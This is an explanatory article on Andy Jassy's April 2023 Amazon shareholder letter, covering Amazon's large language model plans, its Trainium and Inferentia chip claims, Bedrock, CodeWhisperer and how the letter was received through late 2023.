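# Andy Jassy's April 2023 Amazon shareholder letter on large language models

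## Amazon's position in AI before the letter

On 13 April 2023 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, published his second annual letter to shareholders. Most of the letter covers warehouses, cloud computing, advertising, groceries and cost-cutting. One long paragraph near the end covers large language models (LLMs), the kind of artificial intelligence behind the chatbot ChatGPT. It was Jassy's first extended statement to shareholders about what Amazon meant to do with LLMs. Amazon ran the world's largest cloud-computing business and had used machine learning since the 1990s, but it did not launch a chatbot in the winter of 2022–23, when Microsoft and Google both released theirs to the public.

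### Jassy and the annual letter

Jassy joined Amazon in 1997, days after his last Harvard MBA exam, according to DW's *Amazon's Jeff Bezos to step down* (2021). In 2003 he and Jeff Bezos, the company's founder, planned Amazon Web Services (AWS), a business that rents computing power and software services to other organisations. AWS opened in 2006, and Jassy ran it from the start until July 2021, when he succeeded Bezos as Amazon's chief executive.

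Amazon's chief executive writes a letter to shareholders every year. Bezos wrote the first for the annual report on 1997, the year Amazon went public, and Jassy's first appeared in 2022, as SiliconANGLE's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy highlights efficiency drive, AI opportunities in shareholder letter* (2023) recounts. A reprint of the 1997 letter follows each new one. In it, Bezos told investors that Amazon would put long-term market leadership ahead of short-term profit, would make "bold rather than timid" investments, and expected some of them to fail. Amazon's chief executive therefore traditionally uses the letter to ask shareholders to be patient about spending. Jassy made the same request in 2023, using AWS as his example. In 2008, people inside and outside the company had questioned why an online retailer was spending so much on cloud computing.

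Amazon submitted the letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, as an exhibit to its *Form 8-K* (2023). It did so under Regulation FD, which requires companies to give important information to all investors at once. The letter is officially titled "2022 Letter to Shareholders" because it accompanies the annual report for 2022. It is management's own account of the business, and no outside party checked its claims about products.

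### What a language model is, and how a cloud company earns money from it

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The program picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step to produce whole paragraphs. LLMs are one kind of generative AI, which also includes systems that produce images, code or sound.

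Training sets a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. *The history of Amazon's recommendation algorithm*, an article on the company's research site, Amazon Science, explains that engineers generally train neural networks by supplying sample inputs with the outputs they want, and that the training software adjusts the network's settings until the average difference between actual and wanted outputs is as small as possible. For a language model, the wanted output is usually the token that came next in the text, so nobody has to label the examples by hand. During inference, which follows training, the parameters stay fixed and the model uses them to calculate a response to each user's question.

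*AlexaTM 20B* (Soltan, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes how Amazon trained a model of about 20 billion parameters on roughly a trillion tokens. Training took 120 days on 128 Nvidia A100 graphics processing units (GPUs), or close to 370,000 chip-hours. At two bytes each, the model's parameters alone take up about 40 gigabytes. GPUs were first designed to draw images, which requires many small calculations at the same time. Neural networks need much the same thing, and most models of the period ran on GPUs.

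A cloud company can charge at each stage. Customers rent hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks or months to train a model, and they rent chips to run one for as long as people use the application. Jassy told shareholders that most companies were still at the training stage but that most of their costs would come from inference, because they train a model only occasionally while users query it constantly. The cloud company can also sell access to a ready-made model, or a finished application with a model inside. The price of every GPU it buys from Nvidia includes Nvidia's profit margin, so making a cheaper chip of its own lets it keep some of that money or cut its prices.

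Pay-as-you-go pricing also exposes a cloud company to lost revenue when customers economise. AWS (2022) offered its training chip with no minimum commitment or upfront fee, and customers paid only for the computing they used. Most cloud services have similar terms, and in 2022 many customers decided to use less.

### A hard year and a slowing cloud

Jassy called 2022 "one of the harder macroeconomic years in recent memory". Amazon's sales rose 9% to $514.0 billion that year, but its operating income fell by half, from $24.9 billion to $12.2 billion. It also reported a net loss of $2.7 billion, though this makes the business look weaker than it was because it includes a $12.7 billion pre-tax fall in the value of Amazon's stake in Rivian, an electric vehicle maker. AWS earned $22.8 billion in operating income, while the North American and international retail segments together lost more than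 $10 billion, so Amazon would have had an operating loss without AWS.

The cost review that followed led to the largest job cuts in the company's history. Amazon began in November 2022 with its devices and books businesses. In January 2023 Jassy put the total at just over 18,000 roles in *Update from CEO Andy Jassy on role eliminations*. Most were in the retail stores division and human resources, and he blamed an uncertain economy and several years of rapid hiring. On 20 March Amazon announced a second round of 9,000, which Fortune's *Amazon is cutting another 9,000 jobs* (2023) ranked as the second largest in its history. This time the cuts included AWS, along with human resources, advertising and the video-streaming site Twitch. In *Update from CEO Andy Jassy on Amazon's operating plan*, Jassy told staff that the aim was to be leaner while still investing "robustly" in long-term projects,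 and that some strategic areas would keep hiring. The two rounds make up the 27,000 corporate role cuts in the shareholder letter, where Jassy also lists businesses Amazon had shut, including its physical bookstores and Amazon Care, a health service.

In the letter, Jassy reports that AWS revenue grew 29% in 2022 "on a $62B revenue base", from about $62 billion in 2021 to $80 billion. This is correct, but the annual figure hides how fast growth was falling by the end of the year. AWS sales rose 40% year over year in the last quarter of 2021, according to CRN's *AWS Earnings Takeaways*. Growth fell to 28% in the third quarter of 2022 and 20% in the fourth, as Axios' *Amazon CEO* (2023) reported. Brian Olsavsky, the finance chief, told analysts on 2 February 2023 that growth in January had been in the mid-teens. In Amazon's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2023), he dated the slowdown to the middle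 of the third quarter, when businesses of all sizes began looking for ways to trim their cloud bills, and he expected the effect to last at least another couple of quarters.

In his letter, Jassy attributed AWS's slowing growth to "short-term headwinds". He wrote that AWS sales staff were spending much of their time helping customers spend less, because Amazon wanted relationships that would outlast the downturn. He also pointed to a healthy supply of new customers, as Olsavsky had in February. Both men had an interest in this explanation, but it was plausible, since customers who can return capacity at will tend to do so in a bad year. Even so, for a shareholder in April 2023, the division producing all of Amazon's operating profit was growing at perhaps half the rate of a year before, which made it much more important who would supply the computing for generative AI.

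### ChatGPT, Bard and "What about Amazon?"

The AI company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anyone could type a question into a web page and get a fluent answer, and within weeks it had made LLMs a common topic of conversation. Microsoft, which had backed OpenAI since 2019, announced a further multiyear, multibillion-dollar investment in January 2023 and added an OpenAI model to its search engine, Bing, in February. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, a week after OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4.

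The cloud computing behind chatbots was more awkward for Amazon than the chatbots themselves. On the day of the letter, the Seattle technology news site GeekWire pointed out that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service and the rival of AWS. As more people used ChatGPT, OpenAI needed more computing from Azure, and a business that wanted OpenAI's models from a large cloud provider had to go to Microsoft. GeekWire opened its report with the question "What about Amazon?", which it said came up often in industry conversations about generative AI.

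AWS did have AI customers, including Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, which chose AWS as its preferred cloud provider in late 2022. Amazon listed the deal among the highlights of its fourth-quarter results. But Stability AI was a much less important customer to win than OpenAI, and few people would have known that it used AWS.

### What Amazon already had

Amazon's oldest use of machine learning is in its online store. Three Amazon researchers published the company's method for recommending products in 2003, six years after the company began using it. The method treats product B as related to product A if people who bought A are more likely than the average customer to buy B, and the bigger the difference, the closer the relation. Years later the team found that this calculation made many pairs look more closely related than they were, because people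 who buy a lot are over-represented among the buyers of any product and are also more likely to buy everything else. Correcting for this improved the recommendations considerably.

Neural networks came later. In 2014 Amazon researchers began building one to recommend films on Prime Video, the company's streaming service, but in the first tests it did worse than a simple list of the most popular titles. After they trained it on viewing records in date order to predict the next two weeks of viewing, it beat the old method two to one. Amazon's work on recommendations supports Jassy's reference in the letter to 25 years of machine learning, but a system that ranks existing products is very different from one that writes text.

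Jassy wrote that machine learning predicted what customers in each region would order and planned the routes that warehouse workers walked to collect items. Amazon first installed Sparrow, a robot that can recognise and pick up individual products, in a warehouse in late 2022.

AWS already offered two AI chips of its own before the letter. It launched Inferentia, for inference, in 2019. Trainium, for training, took longer. Data Center Dynamics' *AWS makes Trainium EC2 instances generally available* dates its announcement to December 2020, its preview to 2021 and its general release to October 2022. AWS advertised savings of up to 50% on the cost of training a model, compared with its own GPU-based machines, and said that customers could link as many as 30,000 of the chips. But Trainium had been generally available for only six months when Jassy wrote to shareholders, and Amazon's own researchers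 had trained their 20-billion-parameter model on Nvidia's GPUs.

Amazon also had a coding assistant, CodeWhisperer, which AWS opened in preview on 23 June 2022 for programmers working in Python, Java and JavaScript (AWS 2022). It used the programmer's existing code and comments to suggest what should come next. In a demonstration for AWS's *Now in Preview*, Jeff Barr, the company's chief evangelist, began typing a comment about checking whether a number is prime; CodeWhisperer completed the comment and then suggested the function. AWS had trained the underlying model on billions of lines of code, some of it open source and some of it Amazon's own. GeekWire's *More AI for devs* reported that Microsoft's GitHub had put a competing assistant, Copilot, on general sale for $10 a month the day before the preview opened. CodeWhisperer was still in preview at the start of April 2023.

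Amazon had published several language models, nearly all from the group behind Alexa, the voice assistant it launched in 2014. In *Alexa teacher model*, FitzGerald, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2022) trained networks of up to 9.3 billion parameters and then used them to teach much smaller ones, of 17 million to 170 million parameters, a technique called distillation. The small models sorted and labelled requests but did not compose replies. They decided, for example, whether a speaker wanted music or a weather forecast, and picked out the name of the song or the city. In tests on a full assistant system, they lowered an automatic measure of user dissatisfaction by roughly 4% to 5% compared with models distilled from a far smaller teacher.

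AlexaTM 20B, which followed in August 2022, did generate text. Amazon Science's *20B-parameter Alexa model sets new marks in few-shot learning* credits OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 as the inspiration. GPT-3 reads text only from left to right, whereas AlexaTM 20B has one part that reads the whole input in both directions and a second part that writes the output. For 80% of its training, it restored passages that the researchers had deleted, and for the other 20%, it continued a text.

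With about an eighth of GPT-3's parameters, AlexaTM 20B beat it on two standard sets of English language-understanding tests. It also did well against Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM at summarising articles after seeing a single example. It scored 28.5 to PaLM's 12.8 on German news, on a measure that counts word pairs shared with a human-written summary, while PaLM was slightly ahead on English news, 12.2 to 11.7. PaLM was much better at turning short database entries into sentences, scoring 44.4 to 20.0, and Soltan and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models were better at reasoning. That was a serious weakness just before chatbots took off, because people would soon bring them every kind of problem.

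Amazon first released AlexaTM 20B for non-commercial use. On 18 November 2022, twelve days before ChatGPT appeared, it added the model to SageMaker JumpStart, a catalogue of more than 350 algorithms, models and templates for AWS customers. AWS's *AlexaTM 20B model is now available in SageMaker JumpStart* (2022) explains how developers could call the model from their own Python programs. The model had no chat window, so people who could not write code had no obvious way to try it.

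Like the Alexa group, Amazon's search team was training LLMs. In the October 2022 announcement of Trainium's general release, Trishul Chilimbi, a senior scientist at Amazon Search, said the team was training them on products, queries, brands and reviews, in several languages and with inputs besides text. Chilimbi did not give the models' sizes, test results or launch dates.

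## What the letter claimed on 13 April 2023

Jassy told shareholders little more about Amazon's own models than Chilimbi had told AWS customers six months earlier. In the filed letter, he introduced the subject after healthcare and Kuiper, a planned network of internet satellites, as "one final investment area that I'll mention". He wrote that Amazon was "investing heavily" in LLMs and generative AI, which he expected to help the company invent in every part of its business for decades.

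Jassy gave no budget, launch date or performance target for Amazon's work on large language models. He was much more specific about Kuiper, saying Amazon expected to make a standard home terminal for less than $400, launch two prototype satellites in 2023 and have commercial customers testing the service in 2024.

Earlier in the letter, Jassy listed four questions that Amazon asks about any new investment: whether it could be big and earn a reasonable return, whether others already serve the need well, whether Amazon has a different approach, and whether Amazon has the skills or can get them quickly. He partly answered the last two in his LLM paragraph, with Amazon's long use of machine learning as evidence of skill and its cheap chips and choice of models as the different approach. He did not address whether others already served the need well, which was the awkward question that spring,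 and the letter does not mention OpenAI, ChatGPT, Microsoft or Google.

### Amazon's own models

Jassy wrote, "We have been working on our own LLMs for a while now." The Alexa group's papers show that this was true, but he named no model. He believed the technology would "transform and improve virtually every customer experience" and promised substantial spending on it for shoppers, sellers, brands and creators. So Amazon meant to use LLMs throughout its own businesses as well as rent them out.

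In an AWS blog post the same day, Swami Sivasubramanian, the vice president in charge of AWS's data and machine learning services, similarly wrote that "most customer experiences and applications will be reinvented with generative AI". Jassy did not use the word "reinvented" in his letter, and he predicted a smaller change to more experiences. He set no date or measure, so even modest improvements across Amazon's services would confirm his claim.

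Jassy described the technology loosely. He wrote that LLMs are "trained on up to hundreds of billions of parameters", but parameters are part of the model, and engineers train it on data. He also wrote that generative AI is based on LLMs. That leaves out image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which AWS was offering to customers that day.

Sivasubramanian avoided both mistakes but understated the size of the largest pre-trained model of 2019. He put it at 330 million parameters and the largest of 2023 at more than 500 billion, a 1,600-fold increase. But Watanabe (2023), in *Amazon EC2 シリコン革命 / Amazon EC2 Silicon Innovation*, a talk for AWS in Tokyo a week later, listed OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, at 1.5 billion. Using that figure, the increase is a little over 300-fold.

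### Bedrock and the choice of models

Jassy wrote that AWS was "democratizing" generative AI, by which he meant putting it within reach of companies of every size. He said AWS was doing this through inexpensive chips, a choice of LLMs, and finished applications. He wrote only one sentence about the choice of LLMs and named no product in it. AWS customers could already pick models from the JumpStart catalogue, but the new product was Amazon Bedrock, which only Sivasubramanian's post describes.

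Bedrock lets a customer's software send requests to a model that AWS hosts. AWS announced it with models from four companies. AI21 Labs supplied Jurassic-2, which writes in several European languages. Anthropic supplied its chatbot model Claude, Stability AI supplied Stable Diffusion, and Amazon supplied two new models, both called Titan. One Titan model writes text, such as summaries and blog posts. The other converts text into a list of numbers called an embedding, which software can use to find passages with similar meanings even when they share no words. Amazon's product search already used a similar model. Bedrock was in limited preview, and AWS had shown Titan to only a few customers.

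Customers could also fine-tune a model, or adapt it to their own work. Sivasubramanian gave the example of a marketing manager at a fashion retailer who needs advertising text for a new line of handbags. She uploads her best taglines from past campaigns, each with its product description. Bedrock copies the original model, trains the copy on her examples and gives only her company access to it. He wrote that as few as 20 examples would be enough, and that AWS would not use any of her data to train the original model. He gave no test results to support the figure of 20. That number is plausible for teaching a house style to a model that can already write, but much less plausible for teaching it a company's products or procedures.

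Adam Selipsky, who ran AWS, argued that no single model would serve all customers, or even meet all of one customer's needs, according to Fortune (2023). He had good reason to think so, since models differed in price, speed and capability. The view also suited AWS, because OpenAI's models were tied to Microsoft and a company without the leading model does best when customers want several.

Jassy argued for renting models in an interview with the business channel CNBC that morning. "The really good ones take billions of dollars to train and many years," he said of LLMs, according to CNN. He argued that most companies would rather customise a good existing model.

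AWS's own figures imply a far smaller bill, at least for computing. In *生成系 AI の学習向け Amazon EC2 の選択肢*, a presentation on choosing AWS machines to train generative AI, Watanabe (2023) cited an estimate that training a model the size of GPT-3 takes 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips 34 days. At the list price in the same slides, $40.96 an hour for a machine with eight of these chips, the computing would cost about $4.3 million. This excludes salaries, data and failed attempts, and the best models of 2023 needed more computing than GPT-3. "Billions" may have been a fair guess at the cost of a research programme over several years, but it was hundreds of times the cost of one GPT-3-sized training run. Jassy's conclusion still holds, because few companies would spend even $4 million on a model they could rent.

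### The chip figures

Jassy's most precise AI claim comes several pages before the LLM paragraph, in a passage on AWS. He wrote that instances (machines that customers rent from AWS) with Trainium chips were "up to 140% faster than GPU-based instances at up to 70% lower cost" for "the most common machine learning models". Sivasubramanian instead used AWS's earlier figure of up to 50% savings on training.

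A chip that is 140% faster does 2.4 times as much work in an hour. The relative cost of a whole training job is the ratio of the hourly prices divided by the ratio of the speeds. If Jassy meant that the job costs 70% less, Trainium's hourly price would have to be 72% of the GPU machine's, because 0.72 ÷ 2.4 = 0.30. If he meant that the hourly price was 70% lower, the job would cost 12.5% of what it costs on the GPU machine (0.30 ÷ 2.4 = 0.125), a saving of 87.5%.

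The price list rules out the second reading. The largest standard Trainium machine cost $21.50 an hour, 66% of the $32.77 charged for the A100 machine that AWS usually compared it with. If Trainium were also 2.4 times as fast, a job would cost 73% less on it.

Jassy cited no benchmark. The closest match is a result in Watanabe's Tokyo slides, where a Trainium cluster trained the BERT-Large model 2.3 times as fast as a GPU cluster at 72% lower cost. The letter's numbers probably came from this result, but someone may instead have attached an older chip's figures to Trainium. In 2022 AWS was advertising Inferentia, its inference chip, with 2.3 times the throughput of comparable GPU machines and 70% lower cost.

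BERT-Large was a poor guide to the cost of training an LLM in 2023. It dates from 2018 and has 340 million parameters, and The Next Platform put GPT-3 at 500 times its size. The test also used FP32, a 32-bit number format that favors Trainium. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn1 Instances for High-Performance Model Training are Now Available*, the Trainium machine had five times the A100 machine's peak computing power in FP32 but only 1.4 times in BF16, a 16-bit format. Developers of large models do most of their calculations in 16 bits to save memory and time.

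Amazon's researchers later ran a more relevant test. In *HLAT*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained language models of 7 billion and 70 billion parameters on first-generation Trainium and compared the cost of training the smaller one with the cost on A100 machines. Before the letter, Kubo (2022) had reported a BERT-Large comparison in *Accelerated Computing on AWS for NLP*, and at AWS's 2021 conference the executive Peter DeSantis had projected that 130 Trainium machines could do a GPT-3 training run that needed 200 A100 machines.

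| Source | Model | Speed relative to A100 machine | Saving on the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jassy's letter | "most common" models | up to 2.4 times (GPU not named) | up to 70% |
| Watanabe | BERT-Large, FP32 | 2.3 times (GPU not named) | 72% |
| Kubo | BERT-Large | 1.5 times | 57% |
| DeSantis, in The Next Platform | GPT-3 (projection) | 1.5 times* | 51%* |
| Fan and colleagues | 7-billion-parameter LLM | 1.1 times* | about 40% |

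*Calculated from the published results and AWS's hourly prices in 2023.*

On the actual LLM, nearly all of the saving came from Trainium's lower hourly price, because the chip was barely faster. Customers reported no better results. Watashiwa, a Japanese company whose chatbot tells jokes, cut its training costs by 33% by moving from its previous GPUs, and AWS reported that a team in Amazon's own search business saved 30%. The Japanese company Stockmark said it saved 20% in a testimonial on AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn1 Instances*. AWS chose which customers to feature, so these are unlikely to be the worst results.

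The words "up to" make Jassy's sentence defensible, and BERT-type models were common. But a shareholder who read it alongside the LLM paragraph would have expected LLM training to cost 30% of the GPU price, when 60% to 80% was more realistic. This smaller saving also depended on which GPU a customer would otherwise have used. AWS was already previewing machines with Nvidia's newer H100, and promised that they would cut training costs by up to 40% compared with its previous GPU machines.

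In the LLM paragraph, Jassy went further and called Trainium and Inferentia "the most price-performant machine learning chips". AWS's published comparisons were with other machines in its own cloud and did not cover rival chips such as Google's TPU.

For inference, Jassy compared the new Inferentia2 chip only with its predecessor, claiming up to four times the throughput and a tenth of the delay. Watanabe's slides include a better test for LLMs, using OPT-30B, a language model with 30 billion parameters. An Inferentia2 machine produced about 620 tokens a second, compared with 369 for a GPU machine, at 52% lower cost per inference. The slides do not identify the GPU, but the test is still stronger evidence for Amazon's inference chip than Jassy gave for its training chip.

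### Why inference would cost more than training

Jassy's forecast that inference would become the larger expense rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose, for illustration, that training costs $10 million and answering each request costs $0.002. At 100 million requests a day, the company's total spending on inference would pass its spending on training after 50 days, or 5 billion requests.

Less popular products may never spend as much on inference as on training. At 10 million requests a day, the same company would need 500 days to do so, and it might well train a replacement before then. If it retrained the busier model every 50 days, its training and inference costs would stay equal. The forecast is most likely to hold for applications with many users and long-lived models, and for companies that rent a ready-made model through a service like Bedrock. Those companies pay for inference from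 the first day and may never train anything beyond a small fine-tuned copy.

Sivasubramanian used Alexa as his example. He wrote that it received millions of requests a minute, "which accounts for 40% of all compute costs", but did not make clear what the 40% was a share of. If he meant Alexa's own computing costs, then inference accounted for less than half of them, even in a service this busy.

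Amazon had acted on the forecast well before ChatGPT. Sivasubramanian explained that AWS designed its inference chip, Inferentia, first because it expected most future costs to come from inference. Jassy said the chip had saved "companies like Amazon" over $100 million in capital spending. That is under half a percent of AWS's 2022 operating income, so the chip had not yet made much difference to Amazon's finances.

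### CodeWhisperer

Jassy named only one finished application, the coding assistant CodeWhisperer, and wrote that it "revolutionizes developer productivity". AWS took it out of preview the same day, made it free for individual developers and extended it to 15 programming languages.

The evidence was a "productivity challenge" that AWS ran during the preview. Participants with CodeWhisperer finished their tasks 57% faster on average than participants without it, and were 27% more likely to finish them successfully. Sivasubramanian reported these results without giving the number of participants, describing the tasks or explaining how AWS decided who would use the tool. If AWS did not assign participants at random, the CodeWhisperer group may have had keener or more experienced programmers.

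The percentages are also ambiguous. If a task takes 100 minutes without the tool, "57% faster" could mean 43 minutes, a 57% cut in time, or 64 minutes, a 57% increase in speed. If 60% of people succeed without help, "27% more likely" could mean that 76% or 87% succeed with it. Either way, the gain is large for the tasks AWS chose. But professional programmers also spend time understanding old code, fixing faults and agreeing with colleagues on what to build, and a short challenge doesn't measure how much an assistant helps with those. One company-run trial was not enough to support Jassy's word "revolutionizes".

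### What Jassy left out

Jassy told shareholders that LLMs and generative AI were "going to be a big deal". He wrote that he could fill an entire letter with the subject but would "leave that for a future letter".

Jassy did not mention any risk from AI or prospect of regulation, although both were in the news. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, had published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It warned of machine-made propaganda, mass automation of jobs and loss of human control. The signatories included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque, the chief executive of Stability AI, whose models Amazon was about to sell through Bedrock.

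A shareholder letter is mainly a case for the company's investments, and American companies set out their legal and business risks in the annual report. Even so, Jassy discussed both AI and employment at length without connecting them. He attributed the 27,000 job cuts to costs and priorities, and he praised CodeWhisperer for making programmers more productive without saying whether Amazon would need fewer of them.

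Sivasubramanian described some safeguards. AWS had built Titan to remove harmful material from its training data, refuse inappropriate requests and filter hate speech, profanity and violence out of its answers. CodeWhisperer could scan code for security flaws and flag suggestions that closely resembled open-source code, so that programmers could check the licence. He did not discuss whether laboratories should keep training more powerful models.

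## How the letter was received in 2023

### First-day coverage

Reporters split over whether the main news of 13 April was AI or cost-cutting. Axios led with AI and quoted Jassy's "We're democratizing" in its headline, but the article did not discuss the phrase. GeekWire read the LLM paragraph as Amazon's reply to its doubters. It described Jassy as "planting the company's flag" in generative AI and using Amazon's long record in machine learning to argue that the company had been in the field for years. GeekWire also counted one mention of "devices", down from ten in the previous year's letter. The devices business makes the Echo speakers that run Alexa, the Amazon product most like a chatbot.

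Fortune ran two stories. The later one, *Amazon is taking on Google and Microsoft with its own generative A.I* (Bove, 2023), presented Amazon as a new entrant in a race between two rivals. Bove took the phrase "neutral platform" from that day's Wall Street Journal, meaning a place where businesses could choose whichever model suited them. He thought this a tamer strategy than spending billions to own the best model. To show what Amazon had to lose, he cited figures from the research firm Gartner, in which AWS's share of the cloud market fell from 40.8% in 2020 to 38.9% in 2021 while Microsoft's rose from 19.7% to 21.1%. But Bove wrote as if Jassy had launched Titan in the letter, when AWS had launched it. Calling the platform "neutral" was also generous, because Amazon was selling its own models alongside its suppliers' and had none of OpenAI's to offer.

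Fortune's earlier story (2023) was about the markets Jassy hoped to enter or expand in, such as health care, groceries and office supplies. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon CEO Pledges to Keep Investing in Big Bets Amid Cost Cuts* (2023) also mentioned groceries and health care in its opening sentence. SiliconANGLE started with warehouse efficiency and ended with the LLM paragraph. Local outlets carried the Associated Press story, including News4JAX in *Amazon's Jassy says AI will be a 'big deal' for company* (2023). Its headline is about AI, but its first sentence is about getting costs under control. That sentence also quotes Jassy as "spending heavily" on AI tools, though he had written "investing heavily".

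Axios suggested that the letter discussed both layoffs and generative AI because investors were rewarding companies that promised both. Amazon's shares had fallen by nearly 40% in twelve months, while Meta's had risen by nearly 20% since it announced more layoffs and a new emphasis on generative AI. Axios also found the letter short on management philosophy and correctly predicted that it would be a "cheat sheet" for what Jassy would tell investors in the coming months.

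Industry analysts were more interested in Bedrock than in the letter. A day later, Bourne wrote in *AWS' AI clearinghouse faces competition beyond Microsoft and Google* (2023) that Amazon had been more "gun shy" about commercial generative AI than its two main rivals and that Bedrock could be a turning point. He warned that some customers might prefer to run models on their own premises, leaving less revenue for every cloud company.

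### The share price on 13 April

Amazon's shares rose 4.7% on the day the letter was released, according to the Associated Press's *Wall Street rallies and tech stocks leap as inflation cools* (2023). Some market reports credited the letter. Asia Business Daily's *Big Tech Rally on Wholesale Price Cooling... Nasdaq Up 1.99%* linked the rise to Jassy's commitment to cutting costs and investing in technology. Markman, who writes an investment newsletter, credited Jassy's reassurance about expenses and did not mention AI.

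But nearly all stocks rose that day. Before trading opened, the government had reported that wholesale prices fell 0.5% in March, which raised hopes that the Federal Reserve would soon stop raising interest rates. Culp (2023), reporting for Reuters, named Amazon, Apple and Microsoft among the large, rate-sensitive companies that lifted the market most. The Nasdaq index gained 2%. Apple rose 3.4%, Meta and Tesla 3.0% each, and Google's parent, Alphabet, 2.7%. Amazon outperformed these four by one to two percentage points.

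The letter could account for some of that gap, but there is no good way to work out how much. Bloomberg had published its story on the letter by 8:58 a.m. in New York, about half an hour before the market opened, so investors already had both the letter and the inflation figures when trading began. AWS also announced Bedrock that morning. Even if the letter alone had caused a rise, that would not show that investors liked Jassy's AI plans, because the letter also promised tighter control of costs.

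### The April earnings call

Two weeks later, on 27 April, Jassy and his finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, presented Amazon's first-quarter results. AWS sales had grown 16% from a year earlier, to $21.4 billion, and Olsavsky said growth in April was running about five percentage points lower. In *Amazon's cloud business just had its slowest growth in years*, Robison (2023) contrasted the first quarter's growth with 37% in the same quarter of 2022.

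Jassy responded that few people appreciated how much cloud business would come from a "pending deluge" of machine learning, a line that also appears in CRN's *AWS Key To Customer Optimization*. According to Robison, Amazon's shares rose more than 9% in after-hours trading that evening on better-than-expected revenue, then reversed to a 2% loss as investors turned their attention to the cloud slowdown.

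On the call, Olsavsky also gave shareholders a first indication of what "investing heavily" meant. He expected Amazon's capital investment to fall in 2023 from $59 billion the year before, because the company was spending less on warehouses and transport, according to the transcript. He expected spending on AWS to rise, including spending on LLMs and generative AI, but gave no figure for AI alone.

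Brian Nowak, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked how AWS's AI tools differed from its competitors' and whether the new language models had made Alexa outdated. Jassy replied that Alexa already used an LLM but that Amazon was building one that was "much larger, more generalised, and more capable", The Hindu reported. He also said that language models had not been "that compelling" until six to nine months earlier. This view helps explain why Amazon had worked on LLMs "for a while" without releasing a consumer product based on them, although OpenAI had looked at much the same technology and released ChatGPT.

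Jassy also predicted on the call that AI would lead companies to reinvent many customer experiences. Robison attributed this remark to Olsavsky, but the transcript attributes it to Jassy. Some people remember the stronger word "reinvented" from the shareholder letter, but Jassy used it on this call, two weeks after the letter.

### Customers waiting for Bedrock

The most damaging criticism came from Bloomberg in late May, six weeks after the launch. Its story, reprinted in The Star as *Amazon's answer to ChatGPT seen as incomplete*, reported that AWS was asking many customers who wanted to try Bedrock to wait, which made some suspect that the product was not ready. Longtime employees and customers called the April announcement uncharacteristically vague. They said AWS usually launches a product with testimonials from three to five customers, but this time it had one, from Coda, a start-up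 that makes document-editing software.

Even Coda's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, graded the tools "incomplete". An analyst at Gartner thought Amazon felt obliged to respond to its rivals. If so, AWS timed the announcement to respond to the news rather than waiting until the tools were ready, and shareholders who read the letter that day would have overestimated how much AWS had to sell.

The evidence is good but limited. AWS had said that Bedrock was in limited preview, so a waiting list broke no promise, and Jassy had given shareholders no launch date. Mehrotra also expected the tools to become competitive. A cloud company also had sound reasons to go slowly, because language models produce fluent falsehoods and many AWS customers hold confidential data that they would not risk exposing through a hastily built service. Neither reason explains the missing testimonials, since a company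 can test a product cautiously and still find three customers who like it if enough customers have used it.

Two months later, Swami Sivasubramanian, the AWS vice president who had announced Bedrock, told Reuters that thousands of customers had tried it, including Sony, the airline Ryanair and the insurer Sun Life (*Amazon has drawn thousands to try its AI service*, 2023). AWS also added models from the start-up Cohere and announced a tool for building customer-service agents. Access to Bedrock had clearly widened by then, but the customer count came from Amazon, and customers who had tried the service might never pay for it.

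### July: "substance" and safety

In June, Adam Selipsky, who ran AWS, compared the AI race to a 10-kilometre run in which the leaders had taken three steps. Jassy made a similar argument to CNBC on 6 July. Asked about competing with Microsoft and Google, he said, "Hype cycle is pretty different than substance cycle" (lightly edited by GeekWire, 2023). *Andy Jassy dismisses Microsoft and Google A.I. 'hype cycle'* (Confino, 2023) presented this in its headline as a direct attack on the two companies. Jassy's words were milder, though the context left little doubt that he considered their products hype.

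He used "substance" to mean the same three layers as in his letter (chips, models and applications), which he now discussed in more detail. He told CNBC that there had "really been one chip provider", meaning Nvidia, and that its chips were scarce and expensive. According to Confino, he expected six to eight models to underlie almost all generative AI tools, and other companies to build the "overwhelming majority" of applications. If he was right, Amazon could earn money from the boom without owning a popular chatbot, and the argument also served as an excuse for not having one.

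On 3 August, Jassy told analysts that every Amazon business had "multiple generative A.I. initiatives going on right now" (Jones, 2023, *Andy Jassy summed up Amazon's A.I. game plan*). This showed that his managers had taken up the subject, but not whether customers would notice.

On 21 July, Amazon addressed risks that Jassy had left out of his letter when it joined Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in making voluntary AI safety commitments at the White House. The companies promised to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, and to protect the parameters of unreleased models from theft. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and one another, publish reports on what their models could and could not do, and develop watermarks or similar methods to identify AI-generated sound and images.

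The commitments carried no penalties, and those about particular models covered only models more powerful than any already released. The text listed Titan with GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 as examples of existing models, although few customers had used Titan. Those commitments therefore did not apply to the version of Titan that Amazon was about to sell.

### Bedrock's release and the Anthropic investment

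AWS opened Bedrock to all customers on 28 September, five and a half months after announcing it, and planned to add Meta's Llama 2 within weeks. The first of Amazon's own Titan models on general release was the embedding model. The Titan model that writes text, which more closely matched what Jassy had told shareholders Amazon was working on, was not yet generally available.

Three days earlier, Amazon had announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic for a minority stake, starting with $1.25 billion. The full amount was about a third of Amazon's 2022 operating income but much less than the $13 billion that, according to Robison, Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. Jassy said in Amazon's *Q3 2023 Earnings Call* (2023) that Anthropic had chosen AWS as its primary cloud provider and agreed to train and run future models on Trainium and Inferentia. The two companies would also develop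 later versions of the chips together, and AWS customers would get early access to some features for customising Anthropic's models.

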